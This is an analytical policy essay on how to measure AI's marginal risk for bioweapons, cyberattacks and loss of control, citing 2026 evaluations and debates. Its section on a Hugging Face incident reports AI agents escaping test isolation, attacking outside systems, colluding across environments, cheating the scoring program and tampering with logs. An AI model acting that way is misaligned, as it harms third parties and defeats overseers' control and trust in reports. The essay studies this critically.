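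This feature gives lawmakers a fairly precise target. Developers can block dangerous requests and give vetted scientists wider access, as Anthropic does by releasing one model in two forms. A rule requiring such safeguards for models that reach a stated level of biological capability would name AI but still be targeted. One drawback is that filters that stop weapons research will sometimes stop medical research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic chose to block the suspicious work it found without waiting to be certain.

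Voluntary safeguards can also lapse. Constantin reports that for 11 months Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges. An independent check might have found the gap sooner. Filters give much weaker protection for open-weight models. Before release, developers should therefore measure how much more a model would help someone make a biological weapon than an internet search would, and permission to publish the model's parameters should depend on the result.

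Halting the training of stronger models would have more effect on the risk of biological weapons than on propaganda, since newer models do seem to give better biological advice. But the evidence that AI gives weapon makers a large practical advantage is too weak to justify such a blanket measure when a narrower rule can address the same capability.

Governments could require every supplier to screen DNA orders, a technology-neutral measure that would help against attackers whether they learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a doctorate. Governments would still have to account for AI, because Anthropic's tests indicate that current models can get past some screening checks, though not reliably. Suppliers could use the same models to find weaknesses in their screening before an attacker does.

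## Cyberattacks: how the answer depends on the comparison

Criminals and spies were breaking into computers decades before language models existed, so the fear that somebody will use AI to do it is generic unless AI makes break-ins easier or more common. As with DNA screening, the same model can help both sides. If it finds a flaw in a program, an attacker can exploit the flaw and the program's owner can fix it. What AI adds to the risk depends on which side gains more, and the evidence on this has changed a great deal since 2024. The answer also depends on the baseline, and AI companies have chosen several.

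### A low estimate in February 2024

Kapoor and colleagues reached their low estimate, for automated searches for software flaws, by applying the six-step test to open-weight models. The attackers they had in mind ranged from lone hackers to groups working for governments. (Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered are a different threat, which belongs with loss of control.)

They had good reasons for a low estimate. Attackers had used automated tools to look for flaws for years, and some of those tools were free. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone malicious had successfully used an open model to find flaws. Defenders could search their own programs with the same models, and many companies already paid outsiders to report flaws. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than intruders do, so they gain more from software that watches for signs of an attack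 at machine speed. The main argument against a low estimate was that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

The estimate came with three stated assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The third assumption was easy to believe in early 2024, because the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

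### What the 2026 tests found

That description of the early models comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

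A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then exceeded that trend. Only six of the tasks behind these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, so the exact rate is uncertain, but models are clearly completing longer tasks.

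The simulated company was an easy target. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software. The model started with access to the network and wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks if given access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

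OpenAI has made a stronger claim about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High", and in August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

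OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these protections could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Like Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons, the rating is more believable because it inconveniences customers, but it doesn't measure how much more often attackers succeed with the model.

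### Finding a flaw and using it

An attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview had clearly improved at exploiting weaknesses but less clearly at finding them. Across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploiting known flaws, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

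The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. In May 2026, 21 large organisations, including some that used Mythos Preview to check their own software, recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for such work, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, had already used several other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found only one more flaw, which was minor.

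Kapoor and colleagues estimated only the risk from finding flaws, and complained that writers on cyber risk often lump different threats together. Their estimate has held up fairly well, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws and much of the visible benefit in 2026 went to defenders. The larger change was in exploiting flaws, which they did not assess. Epoch AI expects that if everyone could use a model like Mythos, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

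### A lead of a few months

Defenders have better access to the best tools only while the strongest models stay under their developers' control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the strongest closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

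Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus and about $46 with GLM-5.2. The models' safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests.

Even with this estimate, it was uncertain whether an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear by the end of the year. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump of April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open developers would repeat that jump. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. The lead therefore seems to vary, but a defender who plans for a lead of a few months will at least be prepared if the shorter estimates are right.

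A finding of low marginal risk should come with a date, since it may not apply to newer models. Kapoor and colleagues' estimate was reasonable in February 2024, and because they wrote down their assumptions, we can check which ones still hold. Citing it today to show that open-weight models add little to cyber risk in general would mean applying it to models that did not exist at the time and to a skill it left out. The newer tests don't prove that the marginal risk is high either, because none of them compared attackers with and without AI against a network that people were defending.

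### Three baselines

Even on the same date, researchers could compare a new model with the world before modern AI, with the same company's previous model, or with the best models that rivals have already released. The first comparison measures everything AI has added so far, while the other two measure only what the new model adds.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen call the first kind of comparison a pre-AI baseline, for example a world with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warned that with post-AI baselines, each new model may look safe compared with the last while the combined risk becomes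 unacceptable. By contrast, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature safety-critical industries mostly use a stable baseline and check whether the risk remaining after precautions is within limits set in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, offers an argument for moving the baseline. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while careless ones carry on, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. It also acknowledges that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". At the time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, while Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including other companies'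 models, did not.

The forum also proposed four criteria for deciding which risks need these special safety policies. The first is that the model adds to the risk instead of merely replacing an equally effective tool, such as a search engine. The second is that the harm would be severe and large in scale, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage. The third is that the path to the harm is credible, even if it is unlikely. The fourth is that the harm could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse.

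These criteria address much of the complaint that worries about AI are vague and generic, because they require both a path to the harm and a contribution from AI. Job losses would probably fail the fourth criterion, since they build up over years and governments can respond along the way. An attack that shut down several essential services at once could meet all four. But the first criterion works only with a sensible baseline. If "existing tools" includes rivals' models, a dangerous model could fail to meet it because a rival had already released a similar one.

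### Twenty small steps

Suppose that without modern AI, the chance of a major cyberattack in any year is 2%. Every company follows the same rule, which forbids it to release a model that raises this chance by more than one percentage point over the best model already available. Each new model raises it by 0.9 points.

| Models released (invented numbers) | Yearly chance of a major attack | Added by the latest model | Added since before modern AI |
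|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 6.5% | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 11.0% | 0.9 points | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 20.0% | 0.9 points | 18.0 points |

Nobody has broken the rule, but a major attack is now ten times as likely. If the rule had used the world before modern AI as its baseline, it would have stopped the second release, which brought the total increase to 1.8 points. If five companies each released four models a year, all twenty releases would take one year.

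The AI researcher David Krueger considers marginal risk a bad basis for AI policy. He points out that a company can get around a rule based on it by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. In the invented series, a company whose next model would add 3.6 points could release four intermediate versions that add 0.9 points each. Krueger also notes that the total increase grows with the number of developers, so ten companies that each add 1% a month add about 10% together. A yearly limit on the risk each company may add would address the smaller steps, though he had not seen anyone propose one. Only an industry-wide limit would also address the number of companies.

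### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some companies' policies let them relax their own precautions if a competitor is less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, looked at the thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk their models added relative to competitors' models.

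OpenAI's clause, among the most detailed, said that OpenAI might reduce its own requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a similar reduction, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small, and committed the company to then urging the US government to act. Under Meta's policy, a model reached the highest threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this rule would exclude both of two equally dangerous models, because an attacker denied one could use the other.

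The reasoning behind these clauses is sound if a criminal already has a model that will help him, because a second company's refusal then achieves little. But Williams and colleagues show that this assumes the criminal knows about the less careful company's model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. They think the last assumption is unlikely to hold because different models have different strengths. A company would also have to judge the abilities and safeguards of a rival's model from outside, and Anthropic could not be certain whether even one of its own models had crossed a threshold.

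OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival would keep it from becoming the worst company in the industry. But that standard would be low if the rival had released an open-weight model, because users can remove such a model's safeguards.

The reasoning fails for accidents even if companies have perfect information. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever other chatbots do, so a second careless company adds more victims. Williams and colleagues also compare the AI companies to the owners of five asbestos mines. A miner works in all five, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the miner would have become ill even without his mine, but some courts would hold all five liable.

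### Krueger's objection and the three developers

Krueger objects to the small steps and also to developers using one another as the baseline. He imagines a laboratory so careless with dangerous viruses that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory was just as careless, he argues, would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. He thinks "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an excuse for putting everybody's lives at risk. He also considers the comparison anti-cooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build unacceptably dangerous systems.

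One reader replied that people working on advanced AI don't justify themselves this way, because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, not the motives of particular people. His answer seems fair, because companies have written the standard into their policies.

His most practical argument was that considering each company's share of the risk separately doesn't help the companies much. With only three to ten leading developers, he reasoned, each should account for a third to a tenth of the total risk. If the total risk were human extinction, even a tenth of it would be far too much.

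Another commenter showed that the marginal figure can be much smaller than that. Suppose that each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having aligned the system well enough by then to prevent this, and whichever developer gets there first decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is the chance that at least one developer succeeds in building such a system, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first one is not aligned:

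- with three developers, (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%
- with two developers, (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points to a risk of 89.28%. Most of the risk was already there, because a single developer would create a 72% chance of disaster.

Krueger accepted that his calculation had been too simple, and said it works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. When the risks are large, the disaster would probably happen even without any one developer, so each developer's contribution looks small.

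The example supports Krueger's wider point better than his own arithmetic did. The three developers are identical, so each can count itself as the third and report a marginal risk of 2.88 points. The three reports add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the true total. Each report is correct if the other two developers carry on. The commenter himself thought it a major problem that such a calculation ignores the possibility of all three agreeing to stop.

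### One release or the whole industry

Marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about one release, because a company can't recall its rivals' models. In mid-2026, publishing another open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.2 would have given attackers little they couldn't already download, but publishing one as capable as Mythos Preview would have given them a great deal. The company should count all the effects of its decision, including new users and the ways people might combine its model with others. It should also consider how rivals will respond. If their policies allow them to relax their safeguards when a competitor does, the first company to do so may cause much more harm than its own model does.

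A government can make rules for every company, so it has no reason to take their releases as given. It needs to know the absolute risk to decide whether the situation is acceptable. In the invented series, that risk is 20% a year, but a regulator who looked only at the latest model would see an increase of 0.9 points. To judge how much a rule about AI could achieve, the government also has to compare today's risk with the risk before modern AI. Such a rule could remove at most the 18 points that AI has added. Only measures against cyberattacks in general could reduce the other 2. Legislators who write marginal risk into a law should therefore specify a fixed baseline, or the law will become weaker with every release.

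AI mainly gives cyberattackers cheap, skilled labour that needs little supervision. Rules would address this if they required developers to give trusted defenders the strongest models first and to test a model against a fixed baseline before publishing its parameters. A halt to training would also prevent stronger attack tools, but it would deny defenders the same improvements, and open-weight developers who did not take part could catch up. Governments can meanwhile require or subsidise ordinary precautions, which help whether or not the attacker uses AI. AISI recommends regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough activity logs. Its simulated company had nobody watching for intruders, which probably makes it more like many small businesses than like a bank.

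## Loss of control: a risk said to be unique to AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Unlike the use of AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, it does not require a person who decides to do harm. Aaronson, who asked whether the reasons for the 2023 pause would have applied to the printing press, agreed that people who fear loss of control could answer him consistently. Their argument could still rest on false premises, and showing that a risk is unique to AI does not show that it is likely.

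### The argument in four premises

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the argument so that she could look for holes in it. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or something about as bad.) Slightly rearranged, her outline has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training shapes these goals but does not specify them, so a system can end up with goals that its developers never intended.
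3. The systems will become more capable than the people who oversee them.
4. When people discover that a system has the wrong goals, they will be unable to correct it or switch it off.

If all four are true, the future will come to depend on goals that nobody chose.

Here, "goal" describes behaviour, not feelings. A system pursues a goal if it brings about some result fairly reliably, trying another way when the first one fails. Companies want such systems because customers can give them an objective without planning the steps.

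Developers train a model by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, rather than by writing a goal into the program. But models with different goals can earn the same score. Suppose developers train a model to prevent accidents in a factory, and score it by what the factory's sensors record. A model whose goal is to prevent accidents will score well, and so will one whose goal is to keep the sensors from recording any. Developers can't tell the two apart by their scores, even once the models can tamper with the sensors. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, consider sensor tampering a much better example of the danger than a small error in what a model values.

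A wrong goal becomes dangerous because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, a system whose goal was to keep the sensors quiet would be more likely to succeed if nobody could inspect it.

Parts of this risk have precedents. A thermostat pursues a goal in a minimal sense, and a heat-seeking missile does so in a stronger one. People have also lost the ability to correct their mistakes before. Australians never eradicated the rabbits that settlers released, and in 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program spread to thousands of computers. But engineers chose the missile's goal, and the student's program followed instructions he had written, including a mistake that made it spread much faster than he intended. A guard dog is closer to AI, since its owner can't be sure what it learned from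 its training, but it cannot outwit the owner for long.

No earlier machine had goals that emerged from training, and none outperformed its overseers at more than a few narrow tasks. Among technologies, these two premises are therefore specific to AI, as is the combination of all four.

### Doubts about each premise

Grace found gaps in every part of the argument. She pointed out that systems that pursue goals range from a simple thermostat to one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Only systems towards the far end are dangerous, and buyers may not want them. She noted that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

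Jenner and Treutlein accept this for easy tasks, such as driving from one place to another. But if people ask AI to do something humanity cannot yet do, such as preventing all diseases, the system has to find methods nobody has thought of. They expect many of those methods to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

Grace also thought that models might learn human values closely enough. Grace's analogy was image generators, which learned from examples what faces look like and rarely leave out the nose. Jenner and Treutlein reply that imitating examples is different from surpassing them. When developers push a model to produce whatever a face detector rates most highly, the result isn't a face. Work beyond human ability requires that kind of push, because there are no examples to copy.

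Grace argued that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians. On this view, an AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann would not overpower humanity either. Jenner and Treutlein reply that developers will not stop at systems that are only slightly cleverer. Grace recognised that the number of AI systems also matters, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

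She also doubted whether seizing power would be worth the trouble. Taking over the universe would help a little with her own goals, such as finding romance, if it took no effort or money, but it is so hard and expensive that she never considers it. A very capable AI system might find it easier, but nobody knows how much easier. Instrumental convergence is almost obviously true if it means only that resources are useful, but the loss-of-control argument needs the much stronger claim that AI systems will pursue resources at people's expense.

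Whether people can correct AI failures depends on how those failures happen. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Jenner and Treutlein worry that people might not notice things getting worse, or that alignment methods might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. On the other hand, people learn from each failure and can use some AI systems to monitor others.

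Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the total is about 6%. The argument is equally specific to AI in both cases, but far better supported in the first. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Even 6% would be a very high chance of extinction, so people can doubt that extinction is likely and still want precautions.

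### The comparison with corporations

Grace's last objection was that the argument proves too much. In her outline of it, she replaced AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, chiefly profit. Nobody knows how to give one a precise set of humane goals, and a large one can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, corporations should be about to take control of the future from humans. They do cause serious problems, but most people don't consider them a threat to humanity's existence.

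She anticipated the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. If either reply is right, she wrote, defenders of the argument need to include that difference in it.

Jenner and Treutlein distinguish AI from corporations by scale. A corporation employs a small fraction of humanity, its staff only partly share its aims, and they are hard to coordinate. These constraints limit how capable it can become. Developers can keep making AI systems more capable, and copies of one model may work together more easily than people do.

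*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another response to Grace, challenges her choice of corporations as an example. If the most powerful AI systems pose the largest risks, they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations, the governments of the United States and China. This makes the conclusion look less absurd, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals. In the comments on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum copy of Grace's essay, one reader suggested that people terrified of AI might agree that corporations frighten them almost as much.

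Grace's objection succeeds against anyone who argues only that AI systems have goals that nobody can specify perfectly. That worry is generic, because it also applies to companies, armies and churches. The objection doesn't defeat the full argument, but it shows how much that argument depends on the claim that AI will keep growing more capable without needing people who might refuse to cooperate.

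### Normal technology and ordinary bad code

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the pause letter for describing the wrong dangers, later wrote in "AI as Normal Technology" that they expect people to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, as they did with earlier technologies. They also think that people can keep control of AI through auditing and monitoring, without first making every model share human values. They would rely on filters and browser warnings to protect people from fraudulent e-mails, for instance, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can misuse.

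The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replies to the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that monitoring is valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, but doubts that it will be enough later. It compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the other side. The group also thinks that the least careful users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy complicated prediction software, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

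The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They put nuclear war in a different category because more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about it. AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. It also thinks the distinction encourages policymakers to treat great uncertainty as safety.

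The asteroid is a good comparison, and it supports studying the risk now rather than waiting. Astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by measuring the asteroid's path more carefully. The equivalent for AI would be to require tests and investigations that could show whether the premises are true. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes signs to look for. AI is behaving like earlier technologies if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm. It is behaving differently if harm grows faster than oversight, or if systems improve their own training without human oversight.

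One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions already looks doubtful. They expected that AI could not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they thought people were already close to the limit. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters suggest that people were further from the limit than the essay assumed, though they did not test the exact prediction.

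In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024), Konstantine Arkoudas asks why AI receives so much more attention than ordinary software, whose errors had by then done far more damage. He argues that AI's novelty, rapid progress and ability to learn, which defenders of special rules cite, are not harms. Blockchain was new and the Internet grew quickly, but neither fact justified strict regulation. In the United States, separate agencies already regulate software in nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices, and he would continue to regulate the problem, not the technology. He also notes that many AI experts have historically not taken seriously the argument that machines will improve themselves until they surpass people, because they considered it too flawed or too full of missing steps.

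Arkoudas's figures on past damage don't settle the question, because ordinary software has run banks and hospitals for decades, while the concern about loss of control is about systems more capable than any in use when he wrote. An AI system might also find a way around an engineer's fix, which a bug in ordinary software can't do. But Arkoudas is right that being different from other software isn't enough to justify rules aimed at AI, and he fairly asks people who fear losing control to state the harm and compare it with a sensible baseline.

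### Whether "AI" is one thing

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" is too unclear a category to treat as exceptional. People use the word for mathematical methods, individual models, commercial products and imagined future machines. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things that do count may have nothing fundamental in common. For example, a huge language model and a small statistical program can both help detect breast cancer, but they differ enormously in cost and environmental impact.

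Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this confusion benefits the companies, because warnings that a product could end civilisation advertise its power and draw attention away from pollution, lost work and copied art. They use the term "AI exceptionalism" for treating AI as so new that ordinary legal duties no longer seem to fit. They would apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and competition, and add new laws aimed at particular uses. They conclude that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it must fail.

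That conclusion is too strong. "Vehicle" covers bicycles, lorries and hovercraft, and legislators define it differently for different purposes. But Luccioni and LaCroix have evidence that vague definitions cause trouble. Canada's proposed AI law stalled and failed after legal scholars pointed out that it left the definition of the "high-impact systems" it covered to later regulations. This criticism is a good reason to distrust a blanket measure that applies simply to "AI".

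This objection is less effective against the argument about loss of control, which doesn't depend on the word "AI". The argument's four premises concern systems that learn their goals through training and pursue them over many steps with little supervision. A breast-cancer detector doesn't fit that description, and neither does most of what people call AI. Companies may also profit from a well-founded fear, so we can't tell from their motives whether the premises are true.

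### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran with reduced safeguards as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also reached an environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

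Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face. Each agent had a separate test environment. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole hacking test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept cheats, and tried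 to tamper with logs.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The records behind this inference were not fully reliable, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fakes. OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence. METR reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report says otherwise. One reader still objected, in the discussion of a forum copy of the findings titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

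### A containment failure or unrequested goals

Much of the evidence fits an ordinary failure to contain a dangerous test. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their safeguards. Axios reports that a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity on June 27, ten days before the period the investigators examined. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the agents' actions as unsafe. Luccioni and LaCroix also interpret the incident as a containment failure. They think talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of a machine.

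If this reading is complete, the remedies are familiar. Companies should isolate dangerous tests properly, check their defences regularly and stop a test when an alarm goes off. Courts can hold a company liable for damage to others whether its negligence releases an AI agent, a computer virus or a toxic gas. Lawmakers might need to strengthen those duties, but could do so through technology-neutral laws.

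Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI had set them a test of hacking skill, and they attacked an outside company to find out about the scoring. This closely resembles the factory model that learns to keep the sensors quiet. The agents also cooperated across environments that should have kept them apart. One agent refused to take part and called another's actions malicious, so not every agent in that position would have attacked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, so a freak accident is less likely. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

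Under this second reading, the appropriate measures would make no sense for a leaking gas tank. OpenAI plans to change how it trains its models, test their alignment more thoroughly and monitor the reasoning the models write out as they work. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law requiring such an investigation would be technology-specific, because ordinary software has no training that could have taught it to cheat.

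The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. The incident makes the argument's first two premises more believable, because the agents spent days pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not given them. But the goal was narrow and far from a bid for lasting power. The evidence on capability is mixed. The agents produced about 10,000 messages and files a day, far more than a few people could read, but a monitoring tool had detected them. The incident gives almost no support to the premise that people will be unable to correct AI systems, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June and decided not to.

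That decision also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Monitoring produced a warning, but a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Better security would be worthwhile whichever reading is right, and it should be easier to achieve than reliable alignment. But if security were the only safeguard, the agents would keep the same tendencies, and every future barrier would have to hold against more capable models.

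OpenAI is still to blame for behaviour it did not request, as the owner of a dangerous dog is when it bites, because OpenAI trained the models, reduced their safeguards and ran the test. Lawmakers could therefore combine ordinary liability with a targeted duty to contain, monitor and investigate agents that can attack other systems. This duty would have to apply inside the company and before release, because Arkoudas's industry regulators and most consumer protection law deal with products in use, and the model mainly responsible for the attack had never been on sale.

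## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two days later it had 1,293 signatures from about a dozen companies, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, while Meta declined to comment.

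The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Better models would then speed up the work that produces still better models, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. As a result, capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. In the full form of recursive self-improvement, which nobody has achieved, a model would design and train its successor without human involvement.

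The letter's signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask for a pause or describe the tools. They wanted governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

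In a statement of September 4, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to coordinate. Eight days later, Amodei proposed a way to do it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies make models more capable. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as that one, could do catastrophic damage. His plan had three steps:

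1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets other people watch the company but does not slow it down, and that slowing down always depended on somebody else. The second step, for example, would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely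 to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### From September's essay to a draft law

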